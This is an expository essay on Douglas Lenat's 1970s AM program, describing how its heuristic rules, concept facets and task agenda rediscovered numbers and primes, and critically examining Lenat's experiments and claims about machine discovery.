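# The AM program: automated mathematical discovery and what it shows about machine creativity

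## What AM was built to do, and the ideas behind it

AM was a computer program that generated concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics. Douglas Lenat wrote it for his doctorate at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1975 and 1976. According to his thesis, *AM* (1976), the program started with 115 simple notions about sets, such as equality and the deletion of an element, and about 250 rules of thumb for developing them. It started with no notion of number. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) reports that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as unique factorization (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way). AM could only conjecture these theorems because it had no means of proving anything.

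AM originally stood for Automated Mathematician. Lenat told a RAND seminar in *Automating the Discovery of Scientific Concepts* (1976) that he had wanted to call it SAM, for Semi-Automated Mathematician, but the name was already taken. By the time he finished his thesis, he had dropped the full name and used only the letters.

### Proving and proposing

Lenat began his oral examination in May 1976 by saying that finding a few prime numbers from their definition is much easier than being the first to think of singling those numbers out. The text of the talk, Lenat's *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* (1976), also contrasts playing Monopoly with inventing a game as good as Monopoly. The harder activity is theory formation, which means inventing concepts and plausible statements that connect them.

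Programs before 1975 worked almost entirely on the easier problem of proving theorems that people had chosen. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the mid-1950s, looked for proofs of theorems from a logic textbook. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, written a few years later, did the same for school geometry and used a diagram to reject steps that the diagram showed to be false. A machine can check a proof by confirming that each step is permitted and that the last step is the theorem, but nobody had a comparable test for whether a new definition was worth having.

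*AM article for AI Handbook* (1978) gives another reason the early provers were narrow. Many relied on resolution, a single mechanical rule of inference that works on logical formulas about any subject, and there are few rules of thumb for reasoning that doesn't depend on the subject.

Meta-DENDRAL came closer to theory formation. In *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science*, Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg (1971) set out to make a program reason from data to plausible generalizations and then organize these into a theory. The data came from chemistry instruments that break molecules apart and weigh the pieces. People gave the program both the measurements and the task of explaining them, whereas AM had to produce its own data and topics.

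Lenat mentions a borderline case in a footnote. A theorem prover called SAM, while working toward something else, derived an intermediate result that its users recognized as a nontrivial fact of lattice theory. Mathematicians now call it SAM's lemma. AM was an attempt to give a program some of the users' ability to recognize that a result matters.

### Heuristic search, Lisp and bags

Lenat's method was heuristic search, by then a standard technique in artificial intelligence. An old puzzle shows how it works. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program can solve the puzzle by trying every legal crossing from every position it reaches. Or it can keep a list of positions still to explore, score each by how many people have reached the far bank, and always continue from the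 one with the highest score. The score is a heuristic, or rule of thumb. It usually saves work but is sometimes misleading, because at one point in this puzzle two people have to row back, which lowers the score.

AM fits the pattern with two differences. First, its only aim was to keep working on whatever currently rated as most interesting, which it picked from a ranked list of tasks. Lenat gave it no list of concepts to find, so it had no fixed goal like the far bank in the river puzzle. Second, AM's heuristics proposed the moves themselves. In the river puzzle, the rules generate the moves and the heuristic thins them out, so removing the heuristic widens the search. AM had no separate generator of legal moves, and Lenat pointed out that removing a heuristic therefore made the search smaller. The program could reach only what its heuristics suggested, directly or through a chain of other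 heuristics.

Lenat wrote AM in Interlisp, a version of the programming language Lisp, in which programs and data are both lists. For example, (TIMES 3 4) is both a list of three items and an instruction that returns 12. A program can replace TIMES with PLUS in that list and run the result to get 7. AM's definitions of mathematical concepts were short Lisp programs, so it could make a new concept by altering the definition of an old one, then run the new definition to find what satisfied it.

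A bag, or multiset, is a collection in which repetition matters but order does not. The prime factors of 12 form the bag 2, 2, 3. A set would drop the second 2, leaving a product of 6, while a list would treat 2, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 2 as different objects. Ordering is the difference between a list and a bag, according to the thesis's *Glossary of Technical Terms* (1976). Since the order and grouping of factors don't affect their product, multiplication can take a bag of numbers as its input.

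### From automatic programming to mathematics

Before AM, Lenat worked on automatic programming, or having programs write other programs, in Cordell Green's group at Stanford. In *BEINGS*, Lenat (1975) organized knowledge as a community of modules. Each module simulated a human expert in a small field, and all of them shared one internal structure. To build the experimental system, PUP6, he wrote out an imaginary meeting in which specialists together write a program that forms concepts, then made a module for each specialist. PUP6 wrote that program and, with a few more modules, two others.

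But it was brittle, because each module held only the knowledge its specialist had needed in that one conversation. If a user's answer differed from the one in the script, the program soon needed knowledge that nobody had put in. Users also seldom understood the modules' questions.

So Lenat looked for a field where the program would need no English and would not have to produce one particular result. Mathematics met both conditions, and *AM article for AI Handbook* lists other advantages. Mathematical data contain no measurement error, and a programmer who knows the subject can find heuristics by introspection. A mathematician can also drop a line of inquiry at any time, but the article lists this as a drawback too, because a program with the same freedom might abandon every theory at the first real obstacle.

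The plan shrank as the work went on. In the spring of 1975, Lenat still expected the program to attempt proofs and to draw intuition from simulated objects such as a seesaw. His thesis description of February 1976, *Automated Math Theory Formation*, still mentioned proof, but as a less important, occasional activity. It also described AM as only just running well enough for experiments. Lenat took his oral examination on 19 May, and his thesis of July 1976 no longer includes proof. The committee included Newell, Green, Donald Knuth, and two of the people behind Meta-DENDRAL, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum.

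AM's model of mathematical work came largely from mathematicians writing about their own trade. George Polya had argued that they rely on plausible reasoning as much as on proof. When a conjecture's prediction turns out true, the conjecture is still unproved but deserves more confidence. Polya doubted that a machine could ever reason like this, and Lenat printed the remark at the head of his first chapter. Henri Poincaré had argued that combining ideas is easy and that the talent in invention lies in choosing the few combinations that are worth anything. He attributed much of that choosing to an unconscious sense of beauty, and Jacques Hadamard later collected evidence from other mathematicians on the same theme. Lenat hypothesized that a good part of the choosing could be written down as explicit rules.

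*AM article for AI Handbook* describes the resulting model, which also draws on Imre Lakatos. Textbooks state a definition and then the theorem that needs it. A researcher works in nearly the opposite order, examining familiar objects, finding a pattern, and then making up a definition in order to state it. In the RAND seminar, Lenat called mathematics an empirical science, closer to physics than it appears from published proofs. The model also assumes, more boldly, that nearly the same heuristics work in every branch of mathematics and at every level, and that when several apply at once their effects add up. Memoirs by great mathematicians can hardly establish either assumption, but Lenat needed both to keep the program to a manageable size.

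### Primes, worked backwards

Lenat's main argument that such a program could work is an analysis of how someone who had never heard of prime numbers might come to define them.

Suppose this person has the operation "divisors-of", which takes 12 to the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12}. A common rule of thumb is to look at extreme cases. More exactly, if f is an interesting function from A to B, and some part of B is extreme, the rule is to collect the members of A that f sends there. The values of divisors-of are sets, and the extreme sets are the very small ones, so the person would use the rule to sort numbers by whether they have no divisors, one, two or three. Every positive whole number has at least one divisor, and only 1 has exactly one. The numbers with two are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Those with three are 4, 9, 25, 49 and so on, all perfect squares whose square roots are the numbers with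 two divisors.

That coincidence is a reason to look more closely at both groups. In Lenat's account, the researcher then notices that every number seems to factor uniquely into numbers with exactly two divisors. Calling those numbers primes makes the statement less clumsy. If d(n) is the number of divisors of n, the primes are the n for which d(n) = 2.

The thesis gives a shorter version, in which primes are the numbers with the fewest divisors. Strictly, that is wrong, since 1 has fewer. The longer version is better because the rule only produces several candidate classes, and the examples then show which one is worth studying.

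This reduces the invention of primes to the invention of divisors-of. A second rule, "consider the inverse of an interesting operation", reduces divisors-of to multiplication, because splitting a product into its factors is the inverse of multiplying them. The researcher must also have noticed that multiplication can work on a bag. Lenat then continued reducing concepts to simpler ones.

| Concept to explain | Simpler concept | Rule of thumb |
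|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | Divisors-of | Look at extreme cases |
| Divisors-of | Multiplication | Consider the inverse |
| Multiplication | Addition | Repeat an interesting operation |
| Addition | Counting on by one | Repeat an interesting operation |
| Counting on by one | Inserting an element into a set | Find the numerical counterpart of a set operation |

This chain is one of several, and at RAND Lenat reached multiplication by another route. He took a set of 7 things and a set of 8, formed every pair with one member from each, and counted the pairs to get 56. He offered these chains as plausible stories and did not claim that anyone in antiquity had followed them. The reduction stops at notions so basic that it makes little sense to speak of discovering them.

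AM runs the analysis forwards, starting with basic concepts and applying the rules to see what they produce. Lenat gave it roughly the concepts a young child might have before learning about numbers, which he called "prenumerical", a term borrowed from the psychologist Jean Piaget. He had also considered a minimal set of concepts, none derivable from the others, but rejected it because the program would have spent too long on unproductive work.

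Making a discovery is far harder than explaining one afterwards, because the discoverer doesn't know which steps will lead somewhere. On Lenat's rough figures, someone with a few thousand concepts and a few hundred rules has perhaps a million plausible next steps, and it can take months to find out whether one of them leads anywhere. Even the short chain above branches at every point. One could study numbers with many divisors instead of those with few, or repeat multiplication to get exponentiation, then repeat that to get something larger still. Lenat granted that each choice could be justified, but thought the justification would come from hindsight. His remedy was to attach conditions to the rules. The rule "Look at the overlap of two concepts" would apply constantly, whereas "If two concepts overlap unexpectedly, study the overlap" applies less often and has a reason behind it. Other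 rules estimate which concepts deserve the time.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of rules. At RAND, Lenat described two ways to collect heuristics. One was to imagine the system making various discoveries and decide what rules it would need. The other, which he called "somewhat fairer", was to have experts introspect about what guides their research. Someone who picks rules by working backward from the primes has picked rules that lead to the primes, much as PUP6 could produce the program in its script. This is true even if each rule is perfectly general, as "consider the inverse" certainly is. So it matters how many other results the same rules lead to, and how often a person had to choose among them.

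AM's record therefore raises two questions. The factual one is what the program did by itself and what Lenat supplied through the starting concepts, the rules, and his part in running it and interpreting its output. The other is what standard to use for saying that a machine originated a valid concept. Lenat had a working answer to the second question. He said AM had "discovered" a concept if it picked the concept out, for instance by defining it, and rated it worth investigating because of how it arose or because its first examples were surprising. By "new" he usually meant new to AM. He added that people could judge only in hindsight whether a concept was worthwhile.

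## How the program chose and carried out its work

Lenat started AM with a collection of mostly blank records and a set of rules for filling them in. *AM article for AI Handbook* describes AM's only activity as choosing one slot of one record and trying to fill it, and new concepts emerged from that work. Lenat's thesis describes the design in three chapters, although critics later doubted that the code matched the description.

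### Concepts and facets

Each record is a concept, and its slots are facets. AM had about 25 kinds of facet. The table gives some of Lenat's entries for prime numbers, from long after AM had defined them.

| Facet | What it holds | Entries for prime numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Programs that test whether something is an example | The number of divisors of x is 2 |
| Examples | Known cases, with borderline cases and failures kept apart | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 (borderline: 2, 3; near misses: 0, 1; failure: 12) |
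| Generalizations | Concepts with looser definitions | Numbers |
| Specializations | Concepts with tighter definitions | Odd primes, prime pairs |
| Conjectures | Suspected relationships | Unique factorization |
| Interest | Features that make something worth attention | Any link between primes and multiplication or divisors |
| Worth | Overall value, from 0 to 1000 | 800 |

Operations have two more facets. The Domain/range facet records what an operation accepts and returns, so multiplication has the entry "number, number → number". The Algorithms facet holds programs that carry out the operation.

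Lenat fixed the list of facets in advance, as he had done for the modules of BEINGS, and AM could not add to it. Because the list was fixed, AM could treat any blank facet as unfinished work, even when it had no other information about the concept. A new kind of facet would also have needed its own rules for filling and checking it, which AM could not write.

The 115 starting concepts form a tree with "Anything" at the top. Lower down, the tree divides into objects and activities. Activities include operations and predicates (true-or-false tests). The main objects are four kinds of collection: sets, bags, lists and osets. An oset has an order but no repetition, like a queue in a cafeteria. Each kind of collection has its own operations for inserting, deleting, uniting, intersecting and subtracting. Lenat wrote definitions for almost all the starting concepts and gave each a Worth, but left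 most other facets blank. For instance, AM had a definition of a set but no examples.

A concept could have several definitions or algorithms, with labels such as "quick" or "transparent". For example, when AM needed the union of two sets, it ran Lisp's built-in union function, which was fast but which it could not inspect. When it needed a new concept, it edited a slower, step-by-step program for the same operation.

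AM was poor at speeding up its own programs. Its first method for finding all the ways to factor a number was a blind search through bags of numbers. When AM often used a program that was too slow, it prompted the user to supply a faster one. Lenat says this happened for only a few operations, nearly all of them inverses, but it means that a person wrote some of the code AM used to explore its own inventions.

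The original design also had an Intuitions facet, which linked concepts to simulations, such as one of a seesaw. AM could run a simulation but not look inside it. Lenat built several and then removed them, because the only relationships AM found with them were ones he had thought of while writing them. He reports that AM made all the discoveries in the thesis without them.

### The agenda

With a couple of hundred concepts and up to 20 blank facets in each, AM faced about 4,000 possible tasks at any moment. Each task took 10 to 20 seconds of processor time, so a run of a few hours could cover only a small fraction of them. Lenat estimated that an observer would typically consider about six of these possible tasks reasonable. AM's apparent intelligence therefore depended mostly on which task it chose next.

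A task combines an act, a facet and a concept, as in "fill in examples of sets". The agenda lists proposed tasks with the reasons for each, and the main loop is short:

1. AM takes the task with the highest priority.
2. It sets limits on the work. Roughly, the priority divided by ten gives the seconds of processor time, and the priority divided by two gives the number of list cells, Lisp's units of memory.
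3. It gathers the rules that bear on the task and runs them, sharing the time and space among them.
4. It merges any new tasks into the agenda by priority, drops the finished task and starts again.

A rule that has used up its share stops at the end of its current cycle, so it doesn't leave a half-made entry behind.

When even the best task's priority was below a threshold, AM printed a warning, put the task back and ran rules stored in Suggest facets to find new tasks or new reasons for old ones. It also lowered the threshold, which rose slightly after each completed task. Lenat meant this to imitate a researcher whose expectations rise with progress and fall at an obstacle. The loop had no stopping condition, but in practice a run ended after it had used a couple of hours of processor time or about 100,000 list cells.

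AM printed the top few tasks before starting one, and the user could interrupt and send it to a different one.

### Working out a priority

Each reason on the agenda is an English sentence with a rating from 0 to 1000. AM cannot analyze these sentences beyond checking whether two are identical. This prevents it from counting a repeated reason twice, but only if the wording is the same. Tasks similar to the one just completed receive "focus of attention" as a temporary extra reason, which helps AM stay on a subject.

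If the ratings of a task's reasons are R₁, R₂ and so on, the formula is

priority = s × (0.2 × Worth of the act + 0.3 × Worth of the facet + 0.5 × Worth of the concept)

where s = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000, or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

Lenat works through the task "check examples of primes". The act "check" has a Worth of 100, the Examples facet 700, and primes 800. Their weighted sum is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The task has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, and the squares of these ratings add up to 420,000. The square root is about 648, and dividing it by 1,000 gives an s of 0.648. Multiplying s by the weighted sum gives a priority of about 408. AM would allow such a task about 41 seconds and 204 list cells.

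Because the formula takes the square root of the summed squares, extra reasons raise the total less than simple addition would. Two reasons rated 200 each combine to 283, and adding a reason rated 200 to one rated 500 raises the total only to 539.

Some priorities in the thesis don't fit the formula. A sample entry for "fill in examples of sets" has reasons rated 100, 100 and 200, and a priority of 300. The squares of the ratings add up to 60,000, so s is 0.245, and the priority could not exceed 245 even if all three Worths were 1000. With Lenat's figures of 700 for the Examples facet and 600 for sets, it would be between 125 and 174, depending on the Worth of the act. In another example, a second reason raises a task's priority from 200 to 600, although the formula allows at most 100 before and 510 after. Lenat probably made these numbers up to illustrate the method. They don't affect the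 explanation, but they are a reason not to read his worked examples as records of a run.

Lenat acknowledged that the formula for setting a task's priority was a first guess with no theory behind it, and that he kept it because it worked. But he insisted on three properties. A new or better reason for a task must raise its priority, repeating a reason must not raise it, and if two tasks have equal reasons, the one about the worthier concept must come first. He later tested how much the exact numbers mattered.

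Lenat set the Worths of acts and facets by hand, and they never changed. The Examples facet had to rank above the Specializations facet, because otherwise AM might keep narrowing a concept long after no examples fit it.

### A rule at work

*Heuristic Rules* (1976), Lenat's source file for the thesis chapter on the subject, describes the format of AM's rules. The "if" part of a rule is a series of tests, each of which must take less than a tenth of a second and change nothing. The first test specifies which act, facet and kind of concept the rule is for. The others can be almost anything Lisp can evaluate, and Lenat's examples include "It's Tuesday". This freedom later made it hard for AM to inspect its own rules or build new ones.

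The "then" part is a series of actions, and an action can do only three things:

- **Suggest a task.** If a concept has very few examples, propose generalizing it.
- **Create a concept.** If some examples of one concept, but not most, are also examples of another, define the overlap as a new concept.
- **Change a facet.** To fill in examples of primes, go through the known examples of numbers and add those that are prime.

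Lenat's fullest illustration of a suggested task concerns List-equality, the predicate that is true when two lists are the same. AM is filling in examples of this predicate. One rule for finding examples of any activity is to run the activity on random inputs and file the results. Suppose AM tries 244 random pairs of lists and finds that only 2 are equal.

A second rule then applies. It requires a predicate with more than 100 known items in its domain, at least 10 seconds already spent on random trials, and a ratio of successes to failures above 0 and below 0.05. The ratio for List-equality is 2/242, or about 0.008, so AM adds the task "fill in generalizations of List-equality". The reason is that List-equality is rarely satisfied and a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. The rule sets this reason's rating at three times the ratio of failures to successes, which is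 3 × 242/2 = 363.

If this is the task's only reason, s is 0.363, and the task's priority is a little over a third of the weighted Worths. A single success in 244 trials would have produced a rating of 729, and the rule would not have applied if there had been no successes.

This rule doesn't mention lists, equality or numbers, yet AM's early steps toward numbers included loosening equality. Lenat considered it unfair to include a rule that could guide the program in only one situation, and this rule meets his standard. But he also wrote the function that turns rarity into a rating, as well as the functions that rate every other reason. AM could not write such functions, and by Lenat's account, how well it chose tasks depended on their accuracy.

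### How concepts inherit rules

The thesis lists 242 rules, rounded to 250 in its summary. Lenat stored each rule with the most general concept it applied to, under the facet it dealt with, so that AM didn't have to try every rule on every task. The rule about random inputs, for example, belongs to the Examples facet of Activity. When a task deals with a facet of some concept C, AM collects the rules from the same facet of every concept that C is an example of.

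Lenat called this search "rippling". The program followed generalization links upward, then one link from an example to its kind, then generalization links again. It could chain generalization links because every odd prime is a prime and every prime is a number, so every odd prime is a number. It followed only one example link because chaining them can give false results. The number 3 is an example of a prime, and Primes is an example of a concept, but 3 is not a concept in AM. The search followed about 25 links and took less than a hundredth of a second.

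Lenat gives the example of an operation that unites three sets by applying union twice. If the task is to check the operation's domain and range, AM finds rules under several concepts, including Composition, Operation, Active, Any-concept and Anything. One rule under Operation applies when all the inputs are of one kind and the stated output is of a more general kind, and it tests whether the output is in fact of the same kind as the inputs. AM therefore checks whether the union of three nonempty sets is always nonempty, finds that it is in every known case, and narrows the stated output to nonempty sets. The same rule leads AM to check intersection, where it finds that nonempty sets can have an empty intersection.

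AM runs the most specific rules first because they tend to produce more with less work. To find examples of an operation applied twice, a specific rule includes anything the operation leaves unchanged. A general rule for the same job tries to construct examples from the definition, which can take a long time and produce only a few awkward ones.

Lenat discovered how unevenly he had distributed the rules only when he made a table of them. Any-concept alone had 110. The ten most general concepts had 73% of the total, while 89 of the 100 most specific had none. The imbalance affected the concepts that AM invented. When AM looked for examples of primes, for instance, it used rules from Object, Any-concept and Anything. Those rules contained no knowledge specific to numbers and would have worked equally well for sets or lists.

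### Rules that generate the search

AM's rules generated its moves, whereas the heuristic in the river puzzle only eliminates some of the possible ones. In principle, AM could have put any entry in any facet or written any definition, but Lenat thought a program that tried such moves blindly would be slow and achieve nothing.

Lenat allowed a task onto the agenda only if a rule proposed it and gave a reason, so deleting a rule shrinks AM's search. The tasks that only that rule would have proposed never appear, nor do the concepts they would have produced or anything that might have followed from those concepts. The order of the agenda determines which tasks AM carries out, because AM never reaches most of the tasks its rules propose.

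The loss can be smaller than it sounds, because several rules sometimes lead to the same result. Lenat gives two routes to unique factorization that use different rules. AM could also build on the concepts it invented. Once it had multiplication, for example, it could invert it, repeat it or combine it with something else. A fixed set of rules could therefore reach concepts many steps from the starting ones.

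### Ways of making concepts

AM built most of its new concepts by altering or combining old ones. The examples here come from Lenat's thesis, except for the loosening of set equality, which is in *AM article for AI Handbook*.

| Method | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compose | Applies one operation to the result of another | Find a number's divisors, then count them |
| Coalesce | Gives an operation the same input twice | Multiplication becomes squaring |
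| Invert | Runs an operation backwards | Squaring becomes taking the square root |
| Restrict | Limits an operation to a narrower kind of input or output | Multiplication of perfect squares only |
| Repeat | Applies an operation over and over | Multiplication becomes exponentiation |
| Canonize | Finds a standard form for things that count as equivalent | Replace every element of a bag with the letter T |
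| Generalize | Loosens a definition | Equality of sets becomes "has the same length as" |
| Specialize | Tightens a definition | Primes become odd primes |

Canonize, the least familiar of these, starts with two predicates, one looser than the other, such as "has the same length as" and "is equal to" for bags. It then looks for an operation f such that x and y satisfy the looser predicate exactly when f(x) and f(y) satisfy the stricter one. Replacing every element with T is such an operation, because two bags become the same bag of Ts exactly when they have the same length. AM later used these bags of Ts as numbers.

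AM also had the rule about extreme cases from Lenat's analysis of the primes. When AM applied this rule to divisors-of, it created four concepts at once: numbers with no divisors, numbers with one divisor, numbers with two and numbers with three. Each initially received about 1.2 seconds of processor time. The numbers with two divisors, which are the primes, began with a Worth of only 100. When AM applied the rule to the intersection of sets, the extreme result was the empty set, and the new concept was disjointness, where two sets have no element in common.

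AM used domains and ranges to reject combinations of operations that made no sense. For example, it could not multiply the union of two sets by a number, because a union is a set. If the task had a high enough priority, AM searched for an operation that would turn the set into a number. Here it found "length", and the new operation multiplied a number by the size of the union.

When AM created a concept, it first filled in only the entries that would be harder to work out later. When it coalesced multiplication into squaring, the rule it used supplied a name, a definition, the domain and range, and a link back to multiplication. The rule also copied multiplication's Worth of 600. A small change to the definition gave an algorithm, which computed the square of 4 by calling multiplication on 4 and 4. AM added the task of finding examples to its agenda, since this would be no harder later. According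 to Lenat, the next few tasks AM chose produced the integer square root and then the perfect squares.

New concepts rarely received rules of their own. The rule about extreme cases was an exception. It used a template to give the new concept a rule that treated conjectures linking it to the original operation or its inverse as interesting. For primes, these were conjectures about divisors or multiplication.

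### Stock forms of conjecture

AM could not write down an arbitrary mathematical statement. Every conjecture was a new entry in some facet, and it had to take one of a few forms:

- One concept is an example of another. The operation that finds a number's prime factorizations is a function, meaning that it gives exactly one result for each input.
- One concept is a special case of another, or no more special than another. Apart from 2, all primes are odd primes.
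- Two concepts are the same. Inserting an element into a set twice is the same as inserting it once.
- An operation has a particular result, or its results always fall within a narrower range. The product of two perfect squares is always a perfect square.

To find such patterns, AM generally took one example, listed its other properties, and tested each property on the other examples. It then checked the borderline cases separately. If only a few of those failed, it kept the conjecture and noted the exceptions, as it did with the prime 2.

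AM arrived at unique factorization by studying an operation that took a number to the set of all its prime factorizations. For 21, this set contains one bag, made up of 3 and 7. AM compared the result with the kinds of set already among its concepts and found that it matched two of them, sets with one member and sets whose members are all pairs. The second description failed for 8, whose factorization has three 2s. The first held for every example above 1, and AM expressed the conjecture only by changing the operation's range from "set" to "set with one member".

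Testing a conjecture on examples works only if the program has the right examples. Early in a run, AM had examples of bags but not of sets, so it found that every unordered collection it had stored was a bag. This suggested that all unordered collections are bags. A rule for this situation checked whether any other kind of unordered collection still lacked examples. Sets did, so AM stored the conjecture as doubtful and raised the priority of finding some sets. The sets it found then disproved the conjecture.

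Lenat had first expected to need somewhere to store conjectures too complicated for the simple forms. He never needed it because, as he put it, "no awkward conjecture could ever possibly be noticed." He assumed that important theorems become simple given the right definitions. Unique factorization supports this assumption, but AM could state it briefly only because it had already defined primes and the operation that lists prime factorizations. AM could not find a theorem whose key concept it had not defined, however many examples it collected.

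## Experiments on AM, and why it stopped

By March 1976, Lenat had begun to experiment on AM, at first to relieve the tedium of writing his thesis. He would change part of the program, run it again and see which discoveries it still made. Most of the changes took seconds or minutes. Brittleness had spoiled PUP6, and he wanted to know whether AM worked only because he had set its numbers just right.

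In an ordinary run, AM carried out about 200 tasks in an hour of processor time. It reached numbers after about 40 tasks, or 15 minutes, according to Lenat's May draft of his results chapter, *Results* (1976). The run he printed task by task was better than average but missed AM's best discoveries. According to the August text of the chapter, also called *Results* (1976), the runs that produced those discoveries had gone in other directions. Because runs varied this much, any slowdown measured against them is approximate.

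### Worths and priorities

The 115 starting concepts had Worths between 100 and 600, with an average of roughly 200. Lenat reset them all to 200 and started AM as usual. It made the same major discoveries in the same order, though each took about three times as long, and it missed the same ones as before. Most of the extra tasks were aimless and fell between productive stretches, especially near the beginning. Once AM had a specific reason to pursue a line of work, it proceeded as it had in the original run, and the delay shrank as the run went on. Many concepts ended with nearly the same Worths as in the original run, because AM had corrected the bad starting values.

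He then tried two harsher versions. In the first, the Worths of the starting concepts stayed at 200 for the whole run. The delay still shrank, because AM's later work dealt with concepts it had created, such as primes and square roots, whose Worths could still change. In the second, the Worths of all concepts, including new ones, stayed at 200. The delay grew during the run to a factor of about five, and AM jumped between unrelated topics because it had no lasting record of which concepts had proved interesting.

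So Lenat had not encoded the discoveries in the starting Worths, which mainly saved time. The tests of the agenda were less reassuring.

In the first experiment, AM picked at random from the top 20 tasks instead of taking the first. Major discoveries took about three times as much processor time. The slowdown was fairly small partly because AM gives weak tasks little time, so the average allowance per task fell from 30 seconds to 15. But the program seemed far less sensible to anyone watching, because it would drop a subject halfway, spend a dozen tasks elsewhere and then come back. When Lenat made AM alternate between the top task and a random one, the rate of discovery fell by less than half, but he found the behavior almost as distasteful, remarking that people think doing something silly half the time is much worse than being half as productive.

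The factor of three is uncertain. In his working notes of 12 March, *Experiments with AM* (1976), Lenat put the same slowdown at about seven. By May he had changed it to three without explaining why. He also wrote in his thesis that the top task would wait about 10 turns before AM chose it, but with one chance in 20 at each turn, the average wait is 20 turns, which is the figure he gave in the notes.

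The second test removed nearly all of AM's guidance. Lenat kept every proposed task on the agenda, however low its priority, started all the Worths at 200, and had AM choose at random from the whole list, which typically held about 500 tasks. New concepts multiplied, most of them worthless, and AM slowed by a factor of at least a hundred. Because Lenat made these three changes together, their separate effects are unknown. But comparison with the top-20 test suggests that the priorities helped mainly by separating a few sensible tasks from hundreds of poor ones, and that the exact order near the top mattered much less. The rules' suggestions were clearly not enough by themselves, since rules had proposed all 500 tasks and given a reason for each.

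Lenat's conclusions from this test also changed. In March and May he thought that 500 processors, running the whole agenda at once, would speed AM up at most about tenfold. In the thesis he wrote that unlimited processors would speed it up at an ever-accelerating pace. He reports no new run that would explain the change.

In another experiment, Lenat replaced the formula for a task's priority with a count of the reasons attached to it, at 100 points per reason up to a maximum of 1000, and let the newest task win a tie. He "secretly expected" this to make little difference. AM began with bolder tasks than usual, but soon it was choosing tasks with several poor reasons over tasks with one good one. It never checked the examples of any concept, because such tasks had only one or two reasons. This was a serious loss, because in the run printed in the August *Results*, AM noticed both unique factorization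 and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) while checking examples. AM therefore needed the information in the ratings, which came from functions that Lenat had written.

### Taking away Equality

AM usually discovered numbers by first loosening equality to "has the same length as". Lenat deleted the Equality concept to see whether AM would find another way.

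AM never rediscovered Equality and never reached numbers. It spent its time on the differences between ordered and unordered collections, and between collections that allow repetition and those that don't, and it produced many boring results.

AM's later discoveries were less fragile. It reached multiplication by four routes, and it had a second route to the primes. On that second route, AM had found that numbers can be written as sums of smaller numbers, and it had an analogy between addition and multiplication, but some numbers turned out not to be products of smaller ones. Following one of its rules, AM collected these exceptions, which are the primes. Lenat compared AM's progress to a chain with several strands, apart from a few weak spots such as the discovery of numbers. But AM needed numbers before it could discover any arithmetic, so the extra routes didn't help if it failed to discover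 them.

He also tried adding the concept of Cartesian product, the pairing operation from his RAND account of multiplication. This operation is multiplication when it is restricted to the bags of Ts that serve as numbers, and AM now found multiplication this way first. When AM soon found it again by other routes, multiplication's Worth rose even higher than usual, and AM spent longer on related concepts.

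Lenat judged AM "minimally competent", meaning that it seemed much less intelligent if he removed any knowledge and slightly more intelligent if he added some. He suspected that AM would make up for the loss of any one concept if it ran long enough, but he could not test this with an hour of processor time.

These two results bear on how much of the outcome Lenat had supplied in advance. He granted in the thesis that the rules and starting concepts in some sense "encode" AM's discoveries. Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, added that the encoding was neither conscious nor obvious even in hindsight, because almost all the discoveries had surprised him. He could have built in the discoveries without foreseeing them, and the Equality experiment suggests that AM's early steps could have gone only one way.

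### Plane geometry

AM's rules were supposed to be general, but the AI researcher Drew McDermott had pointed out that labeling a rule "for operations" doesn't make it useful for every operation. Lenat tested the rules' generality by giving AM about 20 concepts from plane geometry, including points, lines, angles, triangles and a separate notion of equality for each. He defined each concept and gave the domain and range of each predicate and operation, but added no new rules. This took him about two days.

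AM found examples of all the new concepts and went on to define parallel lines, angles of equal measure, and congruent and similar triangles. It also derived, in several different ways, a relation that Lenat named "timberline". Two triangles have this relation if they share an angle and the sides opposite that angle are parallel, as when a line parallel to the base cuts the top off a triangle. Lenat was surprised that mathematicians had no common name for it.

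An analogy between angles and numbers then led AM to apply Goldbach's conjecture to angles. The result was that any angle from 0° to 180° is within one degree of the sum of two angles from a set containing 0°, 1°, and every prime number of degrees below 180. This holds because every angle in that range is within a degree of an even number of degrees, and every even number from 4 to 180 is the sum of two primes. Including 0° and 1° in the set covers the smallest cases. Lenat had considered Goldbach's conjecture useless and was unhappy to see AM spend time on it. He called the result esoteric, but counted it as one of the two ideas from AM that were entirely new to him. The other was the concept of maximally divisible numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four.

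Lenat concluded that the rules were general and that AM could grow one field at a time. The experiment shows that rules written with sets in mind can produce sensible geometry. But congruence and similarity are looser forms of equality, and AM had already reached numbers by loosening equality. Lenat knew this when he gave the program an equality for each kind of figure, so the new field suited the rules unusually well.

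Lenat's other accounts are also more pessimistic than the thesis. In the May draft of *Results* he wrote that AM was "doomed to failure" at proposing geometric conjectures because it had nothing like the diagram in Gelernter's program. In 1982 he reported that AM soon began to thrash in geometry, as it had in number theory, and that adding rules specific to geometry delayed the collapse. Even according to the thesis, AM climbed one level in geometry, compared with two when it went from sets to numbers to primes.

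### The rules he never removed

Lenat varied the Worths, the agenda and the starting concepts, but he never systematically removed rules. Doing so would have best shown whether the rules were general or had been picked to lead to known results. If removing one rule stopped AM from finding the primes but changed nothing else, that rule would be little more than an encoding of the primes.

Lenat had several reasons for not testing AM with each rule removed in turn. He had added some rules to fix particular faults, so removing them would only bring the faults back. AM had never used some of the others. He would have liked to record each rule's use and results, but he had combined many of the rules into large blocks of Lisp code, where he couldn't trace them individually. Time was also short. A run took one or two hours of processor time, so a single run without each of the 242 rules would have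 taken about 240 to 480 hours, compared with about 500 for the whole project.

Lenat described a less demanding version of the experiment, in which he would stop AM just before a big discovery, delete the rule it was about to use, and see whether it still made the discovery. He put this off until AM was more developed.

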